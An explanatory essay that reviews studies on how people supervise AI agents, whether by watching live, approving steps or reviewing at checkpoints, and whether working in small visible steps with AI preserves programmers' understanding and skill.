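People missed a third of the errors with the diagram and 42% without it. The difference comes entirely from one analysis in which the model sorted numbers stored as text, which puts 10 before 9. Five of six people caught this error with the diagram, and two of six did without it. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to easy access to the data tables, but three extra catches among so few people could easily be luck.

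The diagram made no difference to whether participants noticed omissions. In one analysis, students had asked for the ten employees with the highest current salaries, and many participants didn't notice that the model hadn't excluded people on leave. A diagram shows the operations that the code performs, so it doesn't show that a filter is missing. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) cites an earlier study in which data scientists working with ChatGPT were unaware of the assumptions it made. The 2024 paper's tools list the model's assumptions so that users can edit them, which could make some omissions visible if the model identifies the assumptions it is making.

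Ten of the twelve students felt more confident in the results with the diagram, and they found the work much less demanding. Their confidence seems to have risen more than their accuracy. One participant said the model's tidy code had a similar effect: "This makes me lose caution for logical errors." The success rates don't show whether people spotted errors while the code was still appearing, when catching them saves the most work.

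### When the agent waits for approval

A person who has to approve each step before the agent continues has to keep watching. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this kind of supervision with 248 people recruited online. An agent running on GPT-3.5 handled six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as paying a credit card bill, booking a flight and setting an alarm. It first wrote a plan and then turned each step into one action.

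The researchers varied whether people could edit the plan and whether they supervised the actions. Supervisors saw each proposed action and could approve it, give feedback or specify a different one. The table shows how often the final outcome was correct.

| Task | Neither | Supervised actions | Edited plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (the plan put two actions in one step) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
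| Set an alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip (correct plan, but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The trip task is the clearest test of whether people recognize an error in plain view. The agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Each supervisor could see the request and the proposed action, and had a button to reject it. Supervision raised the success rate roughly fourfold or more, but more than three quarters of the supervisors still ended with a wrong result.

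People were just as trusting of flawed plans. Three of the six original plans had faults, and the researchers asked everyone whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, between 3% and 21% distrusted a given faulty one. The plans looked competent because they were neatly numbered and covered most of the request. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Even so, 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 supervisors changed at least one action.

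Some of these changes did harm. When people edited the alarm plan, which was already correct, its success rate fell from 95% to 75% among those who didn't also supervise the actions. Supervising the actions was safer than editing plans, but it didn't let people fix every error. In the currency task, the agent carried out only one of the two actions in the faulty step, and supervisors who noticed couldn't add the missing one because the plan was already fixed. An interface has to let people correct an error when it becomes visible.

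The tasks were not the participants' own and involved no real payments, and the bonus for a correct result was £0.05. Someone booking their own holiday would probably read the itinerary more carefully. The agent was also weak by the standards of 2026. A better agent would make fewer errors, but it might also write more convincing plans, and people could then get less practice at noticing errors.

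### Checking can strengthen a wrong belief

A watcher usually sees the agent's choice before making her own. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks, may then affect how she checks it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this bias in *Confirmation bias*, with people overseeing an AI they knew was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four hard two-choice questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The AI was right on three of the four. After questioning it for as long as they liked, people were right 71% of the time, slightly less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answer.

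Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't reliably improve their accuracy overall, but they did better on the questions that the AI got wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so the result needs repeating, though it fits older research in which people judged more fairly after considering the opposite view.

The second study gave people much more time and better sources. In it, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, spending about 20 minutes on online research per question after seeing the AI's answer. One group also received research questions that the AI had written to help them check its answer. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% for the group without this help and 75% for the AI's answers. Ten people who never saw an AI answer also averaged 73%. Accepting the AI's answers without checking them would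 have been at least as accurate as doing the research.

After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened with later participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, since people may have counted support for any one of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. Alternatively, the AI may have gotten questions wrong where the easily found evidence was misleading. People's confidence did rise less for wrong answers than for right ones, so their research was somewhat informative.

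These participants judged finished answers in fields they didn't know. The analyst knows her customers and would recognize a genuine order whatever the agent concluded. The result applies more directly to a manager who supervises an agent doing work she couldn't do herself.

### Reading 100 lines a minute

Even someone who is watching and could recognize an error needs time to read. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines of code a minute and a careful reader gets through 10, though reading speed varies a great deal with the code and the reader. After an hour, the agent has written 6,000 lines and she has read 600. Reading the rest would take her another nine hours. If she skims at 50 lines a minute, she can cover half the code as it appears, but she will probably understand less of it.

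She also falls behind the agent almost immediately. After ten minutes she reaches line 100, which the agent wrote nine minutes earlier, and it has written 900 lines since. Any error she finds there already has later work built on it. To keep up, she has to skip nine lines out of ten.

Agents don't write code continuously, because they also read files, run tests and wait for results. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines a minute and a reviewer reads 10. If the agent writes for only six minutes of each hour, it produces 600 lines and she can read them all. When it writes for the full hour, it produces 6,000 lines and she has to choose which to read. If 60 of those lines handle payments, she can read them in six minutes, as long as something shows her where they are.

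Developers may add much less code to the finished product than an agent can write. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a software company where developers who were active in April 2026 averaged about 44 pull requests that month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before it joins the main version. The median one changed 61 lines. If all 44 had been that size, they would total about 2,700 lines, which the agent above could write in 27 minutes and the careful reader could check in four and a half hours. The real total was probably higher, because a few very large changes would raise it. Still, reading the code a developer intends to keep is much more feasible than reading everything an agent writes while producing it.

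### What happened to review at one company

In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged. A study by He, Agarwal and colleagues analyzed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

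| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The company kept up mainly by handing review to software. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. One would expect this pattern if people had less time for each change, though a reviewer may also approve without comment after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong.

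Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and authors who merged an AI-written change were no more likely to open a bug fix afterward than a new feature. Perhaps many changes never needed a human reader, or the automated reviewers caught the errors that people would have caught. But these measures miss faults that nobody has found yet, and they do not show whether the code will be easy to change later. He, Agarwal and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

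Other evidence suggests that the pressure on reviewers is widespread. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents reported more pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. About 80% of changes without detectable AI use continued to get human review. For contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Agents were not yet in use in early 2024, so these contributors were already merging a lot of code that nobody else reviewed. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every group.

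### Agents that run for hours, or in groups

A person can't watch an agent work all night or follow ten agents at once, so the software has to reduce what she sees. Designers can do this in several ways, and each one shifts the risk of a missed error to a different place.

At a checkpoint, the agent stops and waits until a person has looked at its work. The person has nothing to do between stops, but whoever sets the checkpoints has to guess in advance where errors will matter. A summary lets the agent carry on while the person reads a short account of what it did. If the agent didn't notice its mistake, the summary won't mention it. The person also reads the agent's conclusion before seeing any evidence, and Recchia and colleagues' participants grew more confident in wrong answers when they saw them in that order. The tool *AdaLens* (2026) presents a long data analysis as an interactive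 storyline, which the user can also use to steer the agent.

A shared board lists tasks, who has taken each one, and how far along it is. Cursor's board for teams works like this, and software teams can also end up with one by accident. Giles Edwards-Alexander, a technology chief at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes one in *An Accidental Blackboard* (2026). Ten engineers in one room in Barcelona directed many agents to build a system for an airline's control center, which decides what to do when a plane breaks down or a crew member falls ill. They worked from a written specification and a simulated airline, and finished in four days.

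The engineers had told the agents to write plans linked to numbered sections of the specification and store them with the code. To catch faults early, they had also told the agents to combine their work with the main version continually, so each agent received the others' plans and progress. When one agent marked a line of a plan as in progress, the others left it alone. When that agent finished, any agent that depended on the work could go ahead, with notes on how the first had done it. For example, one agent was writing the part that searches for ways to recover from a disruption, while another wrote the part that checks whether a recovery plan breaks any rules. Both plans recorded where the two parts had to connect.

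Edwards-Alexander compares this to a blackboard system, a design from around 1980 in which independent programs cooperate by reading and writing a shared memory. He doubts he could reliably reproduce it, since nobody had designed it. The constant updates also overloaded the system that tests new code, so the engineers had the agents share their work less often, and the agents lost the steady flow of progress reports. He recommends coordinating through a channel separate from the code.

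A board like this lets a human supervisor spend a minute reading a list instead of going through thousands of lines of code. She can see that two agents are waiting for the same component, or that nobody has taken a task. But a line marked "done" is an agent's report of its own work, and has the usual weaknesses of self-reports. Edwards-Alexander describes how the agents coordinated, but does not report how many errors the engineers caught or missed.

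A coordinating agent hands out tasks to other agents, collects their results and brings the person only the decisions it judges she needs to make. She has one conversation to follow instead of one with each agent. However, she learns about an error only if the coordinator detects it and judges it worth reporting, and a coordinator built on the same model as the other agents may miss the same errors they do.

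### The case for watching live

Reviewing an AI's work afterward can't undo an irreversible step, such as emailing a customer the wrong invoice. A checkpoint before every email would stop it, but only if someone thought to set one. A person watching the AI work can also catch risky steps that nobody expected.

Watching works best when people can judge the AI's work against what they intended. Half of the designers in Son and colleagues' first study noticed that the agent had misread their task before it finished. They knew what they had asked for, so they didn't need to check its reasoning or research the answer. WaitGPT's users, by contrast, most often missed errors that they could find only by thinking of a step missing from the code.

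A finished result can also hide how the agent produced it, as the tidy chart hid the deleted order from the analyst. People who watch an agent work also learn what it can do, which helps them decide which tasks to give it next time.

Review at the end also has problems. Work arrives in large batches, often when a deadline is close, and the silent approvals at He, Agarwal and colleagues' company show how people may respond when there is too much to review. If a person corrects the agent's direction early, there is less to review at the end.

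### The case for review at checkpoints

Watching an agent live takes a person's time and mostly saves the agent's. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps of 30 seconds each between checkpoints. An error at a random step will be about ten steps old when the person reviews the work. If she had been watching and noticed it within two steps, she would have saved about eight steps, or four minutes of the agent's time. But watching takes ten minutes of her time whether or not there is an error. As agents get faster, they can redo work in less time, while her ten minutes remain as valuable as before.

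Someone reviewing an agent's work at a checkpoint can read at her own speed, run tests, compare a total with last quarter's and reread passages she didn't understand. Omissions are also easier to judge then. While the agent is working, a missing filter isn't yet an error, because the agent might add it in the next step. Once the agent reports that it has finished, she can reasonably ask where the filter is. Six of the eight people Xie and colleagues interviewed already worked this way, ignoring the code as it appeared and inspecting it afterwards.

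A checkpoint also gives the analyst a chance to make up her own mind before she sees the agent's answer, whereas a person watching live sees each of the agent's choices as it makes them. She could write down how many orders she expects in the third quarter, then open the chart. Recchia and colleagues didn't test this, but it addresses the problem they found.

Checkpoints also let one person review several agents in turn, which she can't do while watching one of them. But checkpoints help only if each batch is small enough to read. A person reading 10 lines a minute covers 300 lines in half an hour, and the agent in the earlier example writes that many in three minutes. The agent would have to stop every three minutes for a half-hour review, or someone would have to decide which parts of its work no person will read.

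## Does working in small visible steps keep people's understanding and skill?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of Answer.AI, thinks people shouldn't let unread code pile up. He and his colleagues recommend writing a line or two, or asking the AI for them, then running the code, looking at the result and correcting the AI's reply before continuing. The steps are small enough that people can read everything. Answer.AI claims that people who work this way will also still understand the program later and become better programmers.

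### The method and the reasons for it

Whitaker demonstrates the method on a puzzle that requires sorting the first of two columns of numbers. He splits the text into lines and checks the output, then picks out the first number in each line and checks again. Finally, he sorts the numbers and combines the steps into a function. He says a single line of code could do all of this, and that people can take bigger steps as they improve. Checking each output gives him a chance to catch mistakes. If he had left the numbers as text, as the model did in one of the WaitGPT analyses, the second output would have shown them in quotation marks before the sort went wrong.

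The AI helps when the person doesn't know how to do a step or why it failed. When it suggests something unfamiliar, Whitaker wants the person to stop and experiment until they understand it. Solveit's learning mode encourages this by having the AI propose small steps unless the user insists on more, and by showing code suggestions on request instead of automatically.

Working like this gives quick feedback. It also gives the AI a cleaner record to continue from, since the page holds notes, tests and corrected replies instead of a trail of failed attempts. But Howard worries most about the person. In an interview transcribed as Solveit's *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, he compares AI coding to a slot machine. The user feels in control because she can adjust the prompt and the tools, but she is still pulling the lever and getting code that nobody understands. Howard says he doesn't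 know whether he would bet his company's product on such code. Rachel Thomas, who co-founded the teaching organization fast.ai with Howard and has since joined Answer.AI, makes a related point in *My friends all hate AI; I just joined an AI startup* (2026). She says people who skip the work of solving a problem can't judge whether the solution is any good, and are less prepared for the next one.

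Answer.AI supports these claims with experience. Whitaker reports that the company does most of its daily work in Solveit, including running its servers and drafting contracts. He says 1,000 people used a preview version, hundreds of them praise it, and they have built a few hundred projects. This shows that people can get real work done in small steps and that some of them love it. Whitaker doesn't compare them with people who worked another way, so this experience doesn't show that they understand more as a result. The users had also signed up for a course that teaches the method, and anyone who found it too slow and left is unlikely to have written a testimonial.

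### Learning a library with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, measured what people learn when an AI helps them write code. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Trio is for writing programs that do several things at once, and the first task was to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run. They gave a randomly chosen half of the participants a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could read their current code and write a complete solution if asked. Everyone could search the web, had at most 35 minutes, and was told to finish as fast as possible. All participants then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

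InfoQ (2026) reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.010). The people with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance. InfoQ calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, so the result doesn't apply only to beginners.

The largest gap was in questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI. More of the errors in the group without AI involved the concepts that Trio depends on. Shen and Tamkin suggest that this group learned by fixing these errors, but they can't confirm it because they didn't vary the number of errors. Their explanation fits Howard's view that people learn by handling the thing they study.

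They also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
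| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the lower half of the table averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the people without AI. The 12 in the upper half averaged about 33%. These results don't show that AI does no harm if people use it thoughtfully, because people chose their own way of working, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better prepared. The group without AI must have included some less curious people too, so those who asked about concepts might have scored above that group's average if they had worked without AI.

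The third row is evidence against the idea that small steps help by themselves. These people went back to the AI between 5 and 15 times and saw a result each time, but they left the thinking about errors to the AI, and they had the lowest scores and the slowest times. People who typed out the AI's code by hand also scored about the same as people who pasted it. Whitaker hopes that having to add suggested code themselves will encourage Solveit users to read it first, and this evidence suggests that the extra step helps only if they do.

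In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the group whose approach was closest to Answer.AI's method asked about concepts and solved their own errors, but it had only seven people. The trial did not assign any group to work with the AI in small steps, participants took the quiz right after the tasks, and none of them needed Trio for their job. Shen and Tamkin expect an agent that does the whole task to harm learning more than their chat assistant did.

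### A tutor that holds back the answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) compared two GPT-4 tutors in high school mathematics classes in Turkey. Nearly a thousand students practiced with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, with GPT Tutor, or with no AI. GPT Tutor drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

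During practice, students using GPT Base got grades 48% higher than students without AI, and students using GPT Tutor got grades 127% higher. When the researchers took the tutors away, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than students who had practiced without AI. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm. PsyPost reports that students with GPT Base copied even its wrong answers and misjudged how much they had learned.

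Solveit's learning mode, like GPT Tutor, holds back complete solutions, and the experiment is good evidence that this matters. It was far larger than the programming trials and tested students on the skill itself. But Bastani and colleagues claim only that the hints prevented most of the loss. Although students' practice grades rose sharply, the researchers reported no gain when students worked alone, which is a weaker result than Whitaker's promise that each task makes the next one easier. The students were also solving school problems with set answers, and they didn't share a workspace with the AI. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both the hints and the teachers' input, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

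### Tests with programmers' own code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) addressed the dispute more directly by testing how well people understand a program they have just made with an agent. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of tic-tac-toe with a larger board and altered rules. Half used an agent that edited their files and showed each change for them to accept or reject. The other half used a chatbot that gave only general pieces of code, at most five lines long, so they had to write the program themselves. Afterwards each student answered questions about their own code. The shares of correct answers were as follows.

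| Question | With the agent | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Students naturally recognize lines they have typed, so the second row may measure memory more than understanding. The result in the third row is harder to dismiss. The groups scored about the same in the last row, which matters most to someone who has to maintain a program. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent learn how the website behaves without learning the code.

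All the students then had 20 minutes to add features to their own program, using only the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well. According to the researchers' statistical model, students who had used the agent benefited from starting with a more complete program but lost about as much because they understood it less.

Students who reviewed the agent's edits more carefully tended to understand more. Seven who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, against 62% for six who let changes through by sending another prompt. But the careful reviewers had also done better on a quiz before the task, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average of about 84%. Answer.AI reads the study as support for writing code oneself in small pieces. The study doesn't support the idea of a shared workspace, because the chatbot that left people with more understanding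 couldn't see their code.

*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) compared seven ways of getting novices to think about AI-generated code, then gave them similar tasks without AI. The most effective was a dialogue in which learners had to say what needed doing at each stage before seeing the code for it. This is the most direct support for working in steps, though the study tested only novices, and Solveit doesn't require people to describe each step first. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes a test of Ivie, which puts short explanations beside code the AI has just written. Programmers answered 90.2% of questions about the code correctly with Ivie and 65.0% with a chatbot in the editor.

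Explanations don't always help. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people read unfamiliar code with or without an AI and then took a four-question quiz. The AI made no difference to their scores, but most scores were near the maximum, so the quiz could hardly have shown a benefit. A measure of mental workload based on reaction times was 11.2% worse with the AI, and it stayed worse during the quiz, after the researchers had removed the AI.

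### Why some people would rather delegate

Working in small steps takes longer, and people who prefer to delegate would say that most code isn't worth the extra time. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), programmers changing an existing program took about 10.5 minutes with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and 21.4 minutes without it, but they understood the program no better with it. Given Howard's worries, this result is a warning, but someone with a deadline could see the same understanding in half the time as a benefit.

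The students in Balepur and colleagues' study mostly took that view. Those who had used the chatbot rated their wish to use it again at 2.7 out of 5 and their wish to use an agent at 3.9. One asked, "What's the point of learning all this" if the AI can do it. Professional developers don't always want to follow each step either. When *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, 66% of responses mentioned more reliable work and 35% mentioned agents that show what they are doing and why. One developer wanted to set limits on what the agent could touch "without having to supervise every action". Review at checkpoints would suit that developer better than a live notebook.

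Delegating may also build other skills. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. About 37% described doing work previously beyond their reach, and 12% described new kinds of work, such as building for agents and directing them. Some reported learning new skills. These are self-reports, and the students in Turkey show how wrong such reports can be. Choudhuri also warns that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so somebody still has to judge it.

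How much the lost skill matters depends on how much the programmer will need it later. Suppose, to use invented figures, that small steps add two hours to a job, and that understanding the code saves her half an hour each time she has to change it. She makes up the two hours after four changes. If a better agent makes most changes by itself, so that her understanding saves only five minutes each time, she needs 24 changes, and many programs never get that many. But a single fault that only someone who understood the code would have caught could waste far more than two hours.

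Whitaker replies that people's skills aren't fixed, and that someone who keeps learning will get more out of each better AI. He even expects her skills to develop faster than the AI improves. He gives no evidence for this, and coding agents have improved a great deal since he made the claim in October 2025. Thomas's argument about judgement is stronger because it doesn't depend on people improving faster than AI. A person who can't tell good work from bad gains little from an agent that produces more work, unless tests or other software can judge it for her.

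### An experiment that could settle it

In all three main experiments, researchers measured what people had learned by having them work without the AI or with a restricted one. But people who delegate to agents don't expect to lose them, except in unusual cases such as the outages and confidential work that Balepur and colleagues mention. It would be more useful to know who does better later with the agent still available.

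An experiment could give everyone the same agent, notebook and real project for several months. One group would work in small steps, and another would hand over whole tasks and review the results at checkpoints. A third would also delegate, but spend the time it saved studying the finished code. Without the third group, the researchers couldn't tell whether people learned more because they worked in small steps or because they spent longer on the work. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the two people who had the AI write code first and asked questions afterwards had a higher average score than any other group that used AI, so studying finished code might work just as well.

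Later, everyone would change their program and look for faults the researchers had planted in it, once with the agent and once without. The researchers would count all the hours each person had spent since the start. Answer.AI should expect the small-step group to start slower, then catch up and find more of the faults even when everyone has the agent. Delegators should expect that group to do better only without the agent. The experiment would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. Shen and Tamkin had 26 in each. Repeating the experiment with a newer agent would show whether the skill is losing its value, as delegators suspect.
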